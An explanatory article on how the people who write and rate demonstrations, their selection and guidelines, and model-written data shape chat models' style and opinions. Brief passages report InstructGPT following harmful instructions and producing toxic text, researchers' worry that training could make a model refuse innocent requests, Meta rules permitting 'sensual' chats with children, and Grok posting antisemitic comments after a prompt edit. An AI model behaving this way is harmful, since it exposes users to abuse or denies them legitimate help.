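# How the people who write demonstrations shape the opinions and style of chat models

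## How written demonstrations make a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers its users as an assistant would. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a large part of the public web, and then train it to answer. Much of this later training is imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and adjust the model until it tends to write similar answers.

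People wrote most of the demonstrations for the first chat models. Anyone who writes an answer also decides how long to make it, how sure to sound and whether to take a side, and the model trains on text that reflects those decisions. The background, opinions and prose habits of a fairly small group of writers can therefore shape the model's answers. It is hard to establish how much they do, because the writers are one influence among several.

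### What a base model does with a question

Training on text prediction alone produces a base model. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

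When given a question, a base model continues the text, which may or may not involve answering. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Lambert also shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar note about the year 2009. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found the same behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments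 instead of a story.

These models contain some of the relevant knowledge (Bush was the right answer), but nothing in their training has taught them to respond to a question by answering it.

### Imitation, token by token

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses written demonstrations to turn a language model into a chat model. Developers pair prompts with written answers and add special markers to show where the prompt ends and where the answer starts and ends. At each position in the answer, the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the answer so far. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the writer used more probable.

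The number that training pushes down is the loss. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the standard form, which developers average over all the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $t$ of the writer's answer after the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the answer. Each token adds its negative log-probability to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model's probability of writing the whole answer is their product, 0.09. The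 loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or 2.41, which is the negative logarithm of 0.09.

The target at each position gives full probability to the writer's token and zero to every other token, including close synonyms. If the writer put "purchase", any probability the model gives to "buy" counts against it as much as probability it gives to "giraffe". The formula also doesn't measure whether the answer is true or useful, so developers have to ensure that beforehand, when they decide what goes into the data.

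SFT uses the same loss as the original training on web text. The main change, as Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can take relatively little data and computation. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, going through the set 16 times. For the largest version, this took little more than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Contractors who compared the outputs still preferred the fine-tuned model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully built prompt.

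### What preference training adds

Most developers follow SFT with preference training. People or other models judge which of several answers to a prompt is better, and developers then train the model to make the favoured kind of answer more likely. Preference training works on whole answers and, unlike demonstrations, also teaches the model what to avoid. Its effects are easy to mistake for those of SFT because both change tone, length and layout, and outsiders usually see only the finished model.

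InstructGPT's hedging may have come partly from preference training, though it could easily be blamed on cautious demonstration writers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and went through the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. They suspected that this instruction contributed to the hedging, because the contractors may have favoured answers that hedged.

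When a developer has released the models from both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, anyone can compare their answers. Lambert compares two versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, on a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback. After SFT alone, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After preference training, it gave similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings.

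### Two answers to one request

Suppose a parent writes that her son is nine and wants a smartphone, and asks whether to buy him one. Two demonstrators, as the people who write demonstrations are known, receive this request. The first writes:

> The appropriate age for a first smartphone depends on several factors, including the child's maturity and how much supervision is available at home. Some parents find a phone reassuring, while others prefer to wait. A basic handset, which permits only calls and messages, may be worth considering as an interim measure.

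The second writes:

> No. Nine is too young. Get him a cheap phone that only calls and texts. He can ask again at thirteen.

The practical suggestion is the same in both, a basic phone. As training material they have little else in common.

| | Formal, hedged answer | Short, blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Written and impersonal | Spoken, with direct orders to the parent |
| Length | 54 words in three sentences | 21 words in four sentences |
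| Layout | General considerations first, suggestion last | Verdict first |
| Stance | Neutral between two groups of parents | Against a smartphone at nine |
| Left unsaid | Any verdict on the smartphone | Any reason, and the fact that many parents disagree |

The loss reflects all of this at once. At the first token, one demonstration raises the probability of "The" after this request, and the other raises the probability of "No". A long balanced paragraph is unlikely to follow "No". If a dataset held the two answers in equal numbers, the loss at the first token would be lowest with the probability split evenly between them, so the model would sometimes start with "The" and sometimes with "No". If everyone in the pool (the demonstrators whose work goes into one model or dataset) wrote like the first demonstrator, the model would hardly ever start with "No". Omissions also matter, because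 a consideration that no writer raises contributes no tokens for the model to learn.

One answer among thousands will have little effect on the model. A manner that runs through the whole pool of demonstrations can have a much larger effect, even if it doesn't reflect anyone's convictions. The second demonstrator may have no strong view about children and phones, and her employer may have asked for short, decisive answers.

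### The people behind a demonstration

A demonstration has more than one human source, the most obvious being the person who writes it. For InstructGPT, that person was one of about 40 contractors. When two of these contractors compared the same model outputs, they agreed only about 73% of the time.

The people who select and instruct the writers also shape the model. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by a screening test, wrote the labelling instructions (the guidance contractors follow when they write or judge answers) and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The researchers wrote that the model was aligned to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's, as well as to the contractors'.

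The people who write the prompts also shape the model, because demonstrators can show how to handle only the requests they receive. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. For much of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. Contractors also wrote some prompts, at first because customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction.

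A model may respond badly to a kind of prompt that was rare in its training data. When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the small number of training prompts with a false premise. If they are right, the error came from the selection of prompts rather than from the writers' opinions or prose.

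### Demonstrations that models write

Models now write many of the demonstrations. Lambert judges that model-written answers have "largely won" in supervised fine-tuning, because strong models write better answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still supply prompts and difficult tasks.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes one such process for producing chat data. The developers took opening prompts from LMArena and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with chatbots. Another company's model, GLM-5, wrote several candidate answers to each prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best. GLM-5 also played the user in later turns, following strategies that people had devised, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. People therefore contributed to the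 prompts and the plan of the conversation, but they didn't write any of the answers.

The largest developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, data from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier GPT models, but does not give the share of each. It also mentions specialised models that may generate examples for instruction following. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists synthetic data from other models, and says that crowd workers did preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not mention them writing demonstrations, but the list is short and does not rule out that someone wrote some. People clearly still instruct the model, since Anthropic aims its later training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

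A model can pick up an author's style even when the author is another model. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers trained copies of one model on different "teacher" models' answers to identical prompts. Each copy's reasoning and answers were typically about as long as its own teacher's. But better teachers did not always produce better students. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on a test called CL-bench and produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a middling teacher produced the best, at 22.8. This is good evidence that the choice of author matters when the prompts stay fixed. It does not settle how much a model picks up from a human writer, especially the writer's opinions.

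Who writes demonstrations, how do developers choose these people, and what do they tell them to write? How does a writer's habit become a model's habit? If a chat model answers opinion surveys much as some part of the population would, can we infer who wrote its demonstrations, or could the web text and preference training explain the match? What happens to a model's opinions when researchers deliberately change the demonstrations? Do regional English and frequently repeated words in a model's output come from its writers, and why do models from rival companies sound so alike? Whose values can a pool of writers represent when its members disagree?

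## The people who write demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies people to write and label training data. The same contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked model outputs and did the main evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with people who did this work full time.

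Customers supplied most of the project's prompts, but most of those went into preference training. For SFT, the contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, or 89%, and then answered them. These figures overstate how many separate instructions the contractors wrote, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked examples.

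The answers were also short. They averaged 38 tokens on prompts from contractors, where half were 18 tokens or fewer, and 88 tokens on prompts from customers. At these averages, all the demonstrations, including those held back for validation, total about 620,000 tokens. That is less than half a million English words, shorter than *War and Peace*, and works out to about 15,000 tokens per contractor.

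Nearly all of the demonstrations were probably in English. The researchers ran an automatic language classifier on about 110,000 items from the whole project, not just the demonstrations, and it labelled 96% of the items as English. They suspected that the classifier made mistakes and that the true share was 99% or higher.

### What 19 survey answers can support

Ouyang and colleagues also sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds, and 19 replied. The published table lists their nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and 5% each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Those percentages fit 18 answers (four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries), so one respondent apparently skipped the question.

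The survey is good evidence that the team of 40 included ten nationalities, but much weaker evidence of each nationality's share. If the nationalities of 22 contractors are unknown, the number of Filipinos could be anywhere from 4 to 26, or 10% to 65% of the team. The plausible range would narrow to about 10% to 40% if the respondents were a random sample of the 40, but a voluntary survey doesn't guarantee that.

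According to the paper, the contractors mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, only 7 of the 18 did, not counting Bangladeshis, because Bangladesh is in South Asia. The paper's description may be based on the ethnicity question, where 10 of 19 people chose "Southeast Asian". The published list of options had no entry for South Asians, so some Bangladeshi or Indian respondents may have picked the nearest one. Alternatively, the researchers may have known where their contractors lived.

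Based on their other answers, the group was young and educated. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35 (73.7%, which the paper's text gives as 75%), 17 had a university degree and none had a doctorate. Men and women were almost evenly split. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair.

The table has no figures on politics or religion, which would be the most useful for understanding the model's opinions. It also counts people rather than demonstrations, so a contractor who wrote a thousand demonstrations has the same weight as one who wrote ten.

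DeepMind's pool from the same year was quite different. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all its participants lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language, and that 81% were white and 54% were female. They judged a model's answers and did not write demonstrations, so the comparison is loose, but the difference makes it hard to describe a typical rater or writer even in 2022.

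### Volunteers, employees and researchers

Several published collections include some information about their writers. Online volunteers wrote both sides of the user-assistant conversations in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). The software company Databricks asked its employees to write Dolly and published a description with the data (Databricks, 2023). *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few examples a model needs, and the researchers wrote some of the examples themselves. Hugging Face's *No Robots* was made without help from GPT models. For *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) invited fluent speakers of any language to contribute through a website.

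| Collection | Size | Source of the answers | Described background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages, of which 69,614 are the assistant's | More than 13,500 volunteers | 89.1% male, median age 26 |
| Dolly | 15,015 prompts with answers | Databricks employees | About 40 countries, mostly men |
| LIMA | 1,000 prompts with answers | 200 answers by the researchers, 750 from web communities, 50 from an older dataset | Researchers at Meta and three universities |
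| No Robots | 10,000 prompts with answers | Hired or invited writers | "Skilled human annotators" |
| Aya | 204,114 prompts with answers, in 65 languages | Volunteers, from 2,997 registered users | 119 countries, 68.1% male, more than two-thirds aged 18 to 35 |

These descriptions vary a lot in quality. OpenAssistant's figures appear to come from an online form that the organisers announced on Discord, a chat service. The form drew 270 answers, from about 2% of the volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be the most likely to reply.

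Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described the people who wrote Dolly's demonstrations in an interview for Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). He said they were close to 5,000 employees, mostly men, with very few doctors or musicians. Databricks says only that "thousands" of employees took part, and warns that some may not be native English speakers.

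Aya has the most complete demographic data, because everyone who registered had to fill in a form. The age and gender figures describe all 2,997 people who registered, but many of them can't have written anything in the final dataset. Singh and colleagues report an average of 24.75 annotators per language across 65 languages, which is about 1,600 people at most, and fewer if some worked in several languages.

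The volunteer and employee pools were heavily male, whereas the two paid pools of 2022 were fairly balanced. One would expect a male skew in projects that spread by word of mouth among programmers, but a handful of pools is too few to establish a rule.

Recruitment channels also visibly affected which languages a dataset contained. OpenAssistant grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source developers, and Singh and colleagues report that 42.8% of it was in English. Spanish was also very common, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. Aya at first let people sign in only through Discord, but the organisers added Google accounts after finding that Discord was blocked or little used in some countries.

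### How few people can write a dataset

A count of contributors can mislead readers about whose writing is in the data. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" wrote a significant part of OpenAssistant, and say this probably over-represents those people's values and interests. They plot the distribution but don't give a percentage in the text.

Singh and colleagues report that the median language in Aya had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the examples, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. A developer who trains on Aya's Zulu examples is training on one person's choice of topics, phrasing and answer length, however many countries the project drew on.

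The project's contributions were also uneven across regions. Asia accounted for 58.8% of them and Africa for 27.4%. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, had the most entries (14,597), while Kurdish had 79. India had the most registered users (346), and several countries had only one.

Aya had so few writers per language that differences between the languages are hard to interpret. Yoruba answers were on average about 26 times as long as their prompts, while Japanese answers were 31% shorter than theirs. This could reflect a cultural difference in conversation, but it could just as well reflect the habits of a few prolific writers or the kinds of question they liked to set.

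One person's misunderstanding can also affect a large part of the data. An Aya contributor submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic in which the "prompt" was an extract from a text and the "answer" was the rest of it, rather than a question and its answer. Imitating those examples would teach a model to continue a text, which a base model already does.

Singh and colleagues also suggest that French examples might mostly cover the history, food and songs of France and include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. They did not measure this, but the possibility follows from how the work was organised, since people wrote about what they knew.

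About a third of Aya's entries are edited versions of earlier text. Most of these were first written by another volunteer, but 21,629 came from other datasets, and some of those were machine translations. Editors made answers 25% longer on average. An edited demonstration therefore combines its editor's choices with text from at least one earlier source, which may have been a translation program.

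Dolly is at the other extreme. If all 5,000 employees had taken part, each would have written about three examples, so no individual could have had much influence. But they all worked for the same company, in the same industry, and presumably shared a fair amount of professional vocabulary. Having many writers limits the influence of any one person's quirks, but not of quirks the whole group shares.

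LIMA's researchers wrote a fifth of its answers, drawing the prompts from their own interests and those of their friends. Their answers averaged 334 tokens, compared with 1,811 for the articles taken from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. As a result, the researchers wrote about 10% of the answer text, while wikiHow's contributors wrote more than half. Most of the rest came from posts on Stack Exchange and Reddit. The people who wrote for these three websites didn't set out to write demonstrations, and nobody surveyed them, so the backgrounds of the people behind most of LIMA's text are unknown.

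### When the writer uses a chatbot

All of this assumes that the named writers did the writing, which was no longer a safe assumption by 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a summarisation task from earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They recorded workers' keystrokes, which can help to show whether someone typed or pasted a text, and ran a classifier built to detect model-written text. Using both methods, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

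The figure comes from one task on one platform, and the researchers warn that it may not carry over to work that suits language models less. But demonstration writing suits them very well. A worker asked to answer a prompt helpfully can paste it into a chatbot and have an acceptable answer in seconds, and Veselovsky and colleagues point out that crowd workers have a financial reason to do so. Contractors whom a developer has screened and talks to every day may behave differently, but the study can't show whether they do.

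Organisers of the open collections anticipated this problem. Databricks told its employees not to use generative AI. OpenAssistant's organisers forbade pasted ChatGPT answers, banned people who posted them, and searched the data for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that such checks can't remove everything, and anyone who deletes the phrase before posting will get past that search.

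If a model trained on "human" demonstrations sounds like ChatGPT, the people who wrote the demonstrations may have used ChatGPT. When researchers compare human-written with model-written data, the same model may therefore have written part of both sets.

### The move to model-written answers

Meanwhile, developers were openly using models to write demonstrations. Singh and colleagues list several early examples. GPT-3 generated the Self-Instruct dataset, and its successor, GPT-3.5, generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples. By April 2023, according to Kilcher and colleagues, most openly available instruction datasets were synthetic. In some others, such as the one used to train the chatbot Vicuna, people wrote the prompts and a model wrote the answers.

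Model-written demonstrations were attractive for their cost and speed, but OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to train competing ones. Tech Brew reports that the first version of Dolly had been trained on ChatGPT output and so could not be used commercially. A month later, Databricks turned to its employees for demonstrations to avoid this restriction.

The quality of model-written answers was in doubt at first. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same 65-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written ones, and crowd workers tended to prefer the LIMA version's answers. People had written nearly all of LIMA's answers, but the researchers had also selected them carefully for quality and variety, so the result doesn't show how much human authorship mattered. Models later improved enough that Lambert judged model-written answers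 had largely won out over human-written ones.

Human text was still useful as a starting point for generating more. Databricks suggested giving its employees' prompts to a large open model as examples, so that the model could produce millions more. In a dataset made that way, 15,000 human examples would influence a much larger amount of model-written text.

Nvidia used no human-written answers to make the chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a recent open model, though the model's full SFT mixture may include some.

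*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, argues that when developers use a language model to judge training data, the model and whoever prompts it take over important decisions from the people who contribute the data. The same seems to apply when a model writes the answers. One model following one prompt will also vary much less than forty contractors, who disagree with one another and bring different habits to the work.

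### Specialists, and what developers disclose

The demonstrations that people still write increasingly come from specialists. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit freelancers with professional or academic training and supply their work to AI developers. This fits Lambert's exception for the hardest reasoning problems, where people can still write better answers than models. However, specialists also set problems and grade answers, so a developer may hire one of these firms without getting any demonstrations from it.

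Very little is public about who writes demonstrations. OpenAI and Anthropic name only broad groups, such as experienced professionals and crowd workers. Readers can't tell from these labels which countries the writers come from, what education they have, what they are paid, or how much of the text the most prolific of them wrote. The 2022 survey of InstructGPT's contractors, which received 19 replies, gives more information about country and education. Anyone who wants to compare a current model's opinions with its writers' backgrounds has to use data on groups of writers from several years ago, or guess.

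## How writers are chosen and what they are told

A developer can influence demonstrations it doesn't write by choosing the writers and giving them guidance. Ouyang and colleagues described both for InstructGPT in more detail than developers usually give.

### InstructGPT's screening test

The researchers wanted contractors who would notice harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Candidates went through four steps:

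1. They flagged sensitive items in a set of prompts and answers. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. The researchers had flagged the same items themselves, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. They ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality. The researchers compared these rankings with their own.
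3. They wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 and gave every candidate an average.
4. They named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. For legal reasons OpenAI couldn't hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered a broad range of areas between them.

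The cut-offs were 75% agreement in the flagging and ranking steps and 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The researchers treated these as soft limits and made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results.

Every step except the self-assessment measured how closely a candidate's judgements matched the researchers'. An answer that takes a side on abortion and argues it well might get a 7 from one research team and a 3 from another. The people who passed therefore already largely agreed with the researchers before reading any instructions for the job. Some of that agreement is competence, since any careful reader will rank an accurate summary above a garbled one. But the test couldn't separate competence from shared taste, because it used the researchers' own judgements as the answer key.

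It is hard to tell how strict the test was. The paper doesn't report how many candidates failed, and 75% agreement on flagging could be easy to reach. If a quarter of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%. The ranking cut-off looks more demanding. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a candidate who scored 75% may have been about as close to the researchers as they were to each other.

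OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These people wrote no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors, so the screening evidently didn't produce an unusually uniform team. But only about 7% of the prompts in the ranking data involved sensitive content, so both results mostly concern everyday requests. They provide little evidence about politics or morals, where agreement with the researchers would matter most.

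Sensitive prompts were rarer still among the demonstrations, at about 1%, although nearly 9% of the prompts asked for opinionated content.

### Instructions and a chat room

New contractors went through an introduction to the project and received detailed instructions for each task. All 19 contractors who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. After the introduction, a researcher could use one reply in the shared chat room to settle how the whole team handled a type of request, so the researcher's opinion could end up in demonstrations they never read. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the data and the model, but did not measure this.

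While collecting training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They hadn't done this during training because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, and they worried that the model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

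A demonstrator who received a harmful request was therefore supposed to favour helping. The finished model followed harmful instructions in most cases, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The order of priorities is a plausible cause, but they didn't train a second model with the order reversed.

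The paper prints a long extract from the instructions for evaluating answers, which readers could easily mistake for the instructions for writing demonstrations. Contractors were to look for clear language without rambling, and not to assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." In borderline cases, contractors were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

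That last rule favours the polite, businesslike manner of a service desk. Contractors also had to record whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, expressed an opinion or made a moral judgement. Marking an answer in one of these ways didn't necessarily lower its rank, but the form drew contractors' attention to whether answers favoured one side.

### Why InstructGPT hedged

Ouyang and colleagues attributed InstructGPT's hedging partly to an instruction that told contractors to reward epistemic humility. This instruction would have worked through preference training, so it could have made the model hedge even if none of the demonstrations did. If contractors ranked hedged answers higher, a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict their rankings, would have given such answers higher scores. Training InstructGPT to earn high scores would then have made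 it hedge more.

The researchers did not test the explanation. They showed a few prompts they had picked to illustrate the fault, and compared InstructGPT's answers only with GPT-3's. They didn't report how many answers were hedged, or show how the model trained on demonstrations alone answered the same prompts. That comparison would indicate whether the hedging appeared before or after preference training. Testing the instruction itself would require training one model on rankings from contractors asked to reward humility and another on rankings from contractors who weren't.

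Demonstrations may also have contributed, since the people who ranked answers wrote demonstrations too, with guidance from the same researchers. Not all of that guidance encouraged hedging, as the Hillary Clinton example shows.

### Writers copy the examples they see

Instructions' effect on writers is easier to measure than their effect on a finished model. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets used to test how well models understood language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained an average of 8.4 examples. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues found the most common phrase in the examples, counting close variants as the same phrase, and then searched for it in the crowdworkers' questions.

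On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed the same pattern, and so did about 61% of the collected questions.

| Dataset | Pattern | Share of examples in the instructions | Share of collected test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration questions) | "How long did..." | 100% | 87.6% |
| CLARIQ | "Are you...", "Would you...", "Do you..." | 72.2% | 89% |
| DROP | "How many yards...", "How many points..." | 70% | 62.5% |
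| Quoref | "What is the name..." | 36.4% | 60% |

Parmar and colleagues found that in five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was even more common in what crowdworkers wrote than in the instructions. The instructions for those five included between 7 and 18 examples each, so giving writers more examples didn't reliably prevent copying.

Some of this repetition could have occurred without the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. The share of duration questions using "how long" rose from 38% without examples to 68% with them. For the other task, the share using "what is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The number of distinct patterns fell from 10 to 4 in one task and from 9 to 5 in the other. The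 sample is small, but the examples were the difference between the two versions, so this is fairly good evidence that they caused much of the repetition.

Copying also made models look better than they were. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the datasets, using only the questions that followed the pattern. They scored the models from 0 to 100 by how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it.

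Questions without the pattern may be harder, which would explain only part of the gap. When the researchers trained the same models on all the questions, the score on those without the pattern rose from 42.2 to 52.4, while the score on those with it hardly changed, at 56.4. That left a gap of about 7%. Since most test questions followed the pattern, the overall score still overstated the models' ability.

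Parmar and colleagues concluded that larger models were less sensitive to the problem. After training on patterned questions alone, the gap was 8% for the larger version of T5, one of the models tested, and averaged 24.5% for the smaller models. But that average includes DROP, which had by far the widest gap and has no result for the larger model. Without DROP, the average is about 16%. For BART, another model, the gap after training on all the questions was 10.5% for the small version and 10.4% for the large one. Size may help, but these results don't show that it does so consistently.

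These crowdworkers were writing test questions, not demonstrations, and the models were tiny by current standards. But people who write demonstrations probably copy examples too. If every sample answer in a developer's guide opens by restating the question, many demonstrators will open their answers that way, even if they wouldn't have otherwise. Parmar and colleagues suggested showing each writer a different random selection from a varied and growing set of examples.

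### Guidelines reported in 2025 and 2026

Most of what outsiders know about recent labelling instructions comes from leaks, and much of it concerns people who judge answers. Politics featured most prominently in a dispute about Apple. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises an investigation in which the news outlet Politico compared two versions of the guidance for Apple's models. About 200 people in Barcelona worked with this guidance for Transperfect, a subcontractor.

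The older version was from 2024 and the newer one from March 2025, after Donald Trump's return to office. According to Politico, the newer version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, elections, vaccines, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave workers more detail on handling material about Trump, but didn't change how the model should respond to questions about him.

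Apple said it had not changed its approach and that outside companies help evaluate its models on topics it updates regularly. It did not deny the specific edits. Transperfect called the claims "completely false" without specifying which ones, and said that none of more than 70 updates in the past year had changed any policy. AppleInsider, a site that covers Apple, argued that Politico had misrepresented a guideline update as a political conspiracy.

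The edits fit either reading. Workers who see vaccines on a list of sensitive topics know to take more care with them, but not which view to favour. The result could be more balanced answers, more evasive ones or no visible change.

Surge AI hires contractors to help train models such as Claude, and refusals are a major subject of its safety guidelines. Futurism reports that the magazine *Inc.* uncovered these guidelines, which were last updated in July 2024. They cover medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, and give workers an example of when a chatbot should refuse. Because the developer gets contractors through Surge AI, the company's staff may also influence which requests the models refuse.

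Other rules set out what a chatbot may do, which is not necessarily what the company would most like it to do. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, quotes a Reuters report on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Its rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children and false medical information.

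OpenAI gives close attention to tone. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several ChatGPT answers. An excellent answer should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also work to make ChatGPT less flattering and to stop it presenting itself as human. OpenAI told Cox that a filter removes personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that the filter makes mistakes.

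Contractors and the reviewers who check their work must decide largely for themselves what "appropriately warm" means. In a follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox describes how reviewers look for signs that contractors have used AI, such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. Reviewers may not use detection software or tell contractors what made them suspicious. Mercor, a firm that employed two of Cox's sources, said it bans language models from its projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

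These checks could change how even honest workers write, because someone who naturally uses em dashes now has a reason to stop. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

Some instructions deal with a single model's known weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes project documents that Scale AI had left open to the public. At least seven were Google manuals that told contractors how to address problems with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as its trouble with complex questions. One project for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of topics. Google and xAI declined to comment.

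### From a guideline to a model's behaviour

A leaked guideline is good evidence of what a company asked for, but it doesn't show that the guideline changed the model. To show that in Apple's case, someone would have to compare the model's answers from before and after March 2025 and rule out every other change to its training.

Workers don't always follow instructions. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating prompts.

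A model can also depart from its developer's stated aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out detailed rules for how its models should behave, and the April 2025 version uses neutrality in political discussion to explain why a model needs default behaviour. The October 2025 version acknowledges that OpenAI's public models did not yet fully reflect the rules. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, also describes significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave.

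A model's politics can also shift without any new work from demonstrators or raters. In July 2025, xAI edited the standing instructions that its chatbot, Grok, receives along with users' messages. The new text told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The instructions also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part too. Still, someone who saw only the posts might have blamed the people who wrote or rated Grok's training answers.

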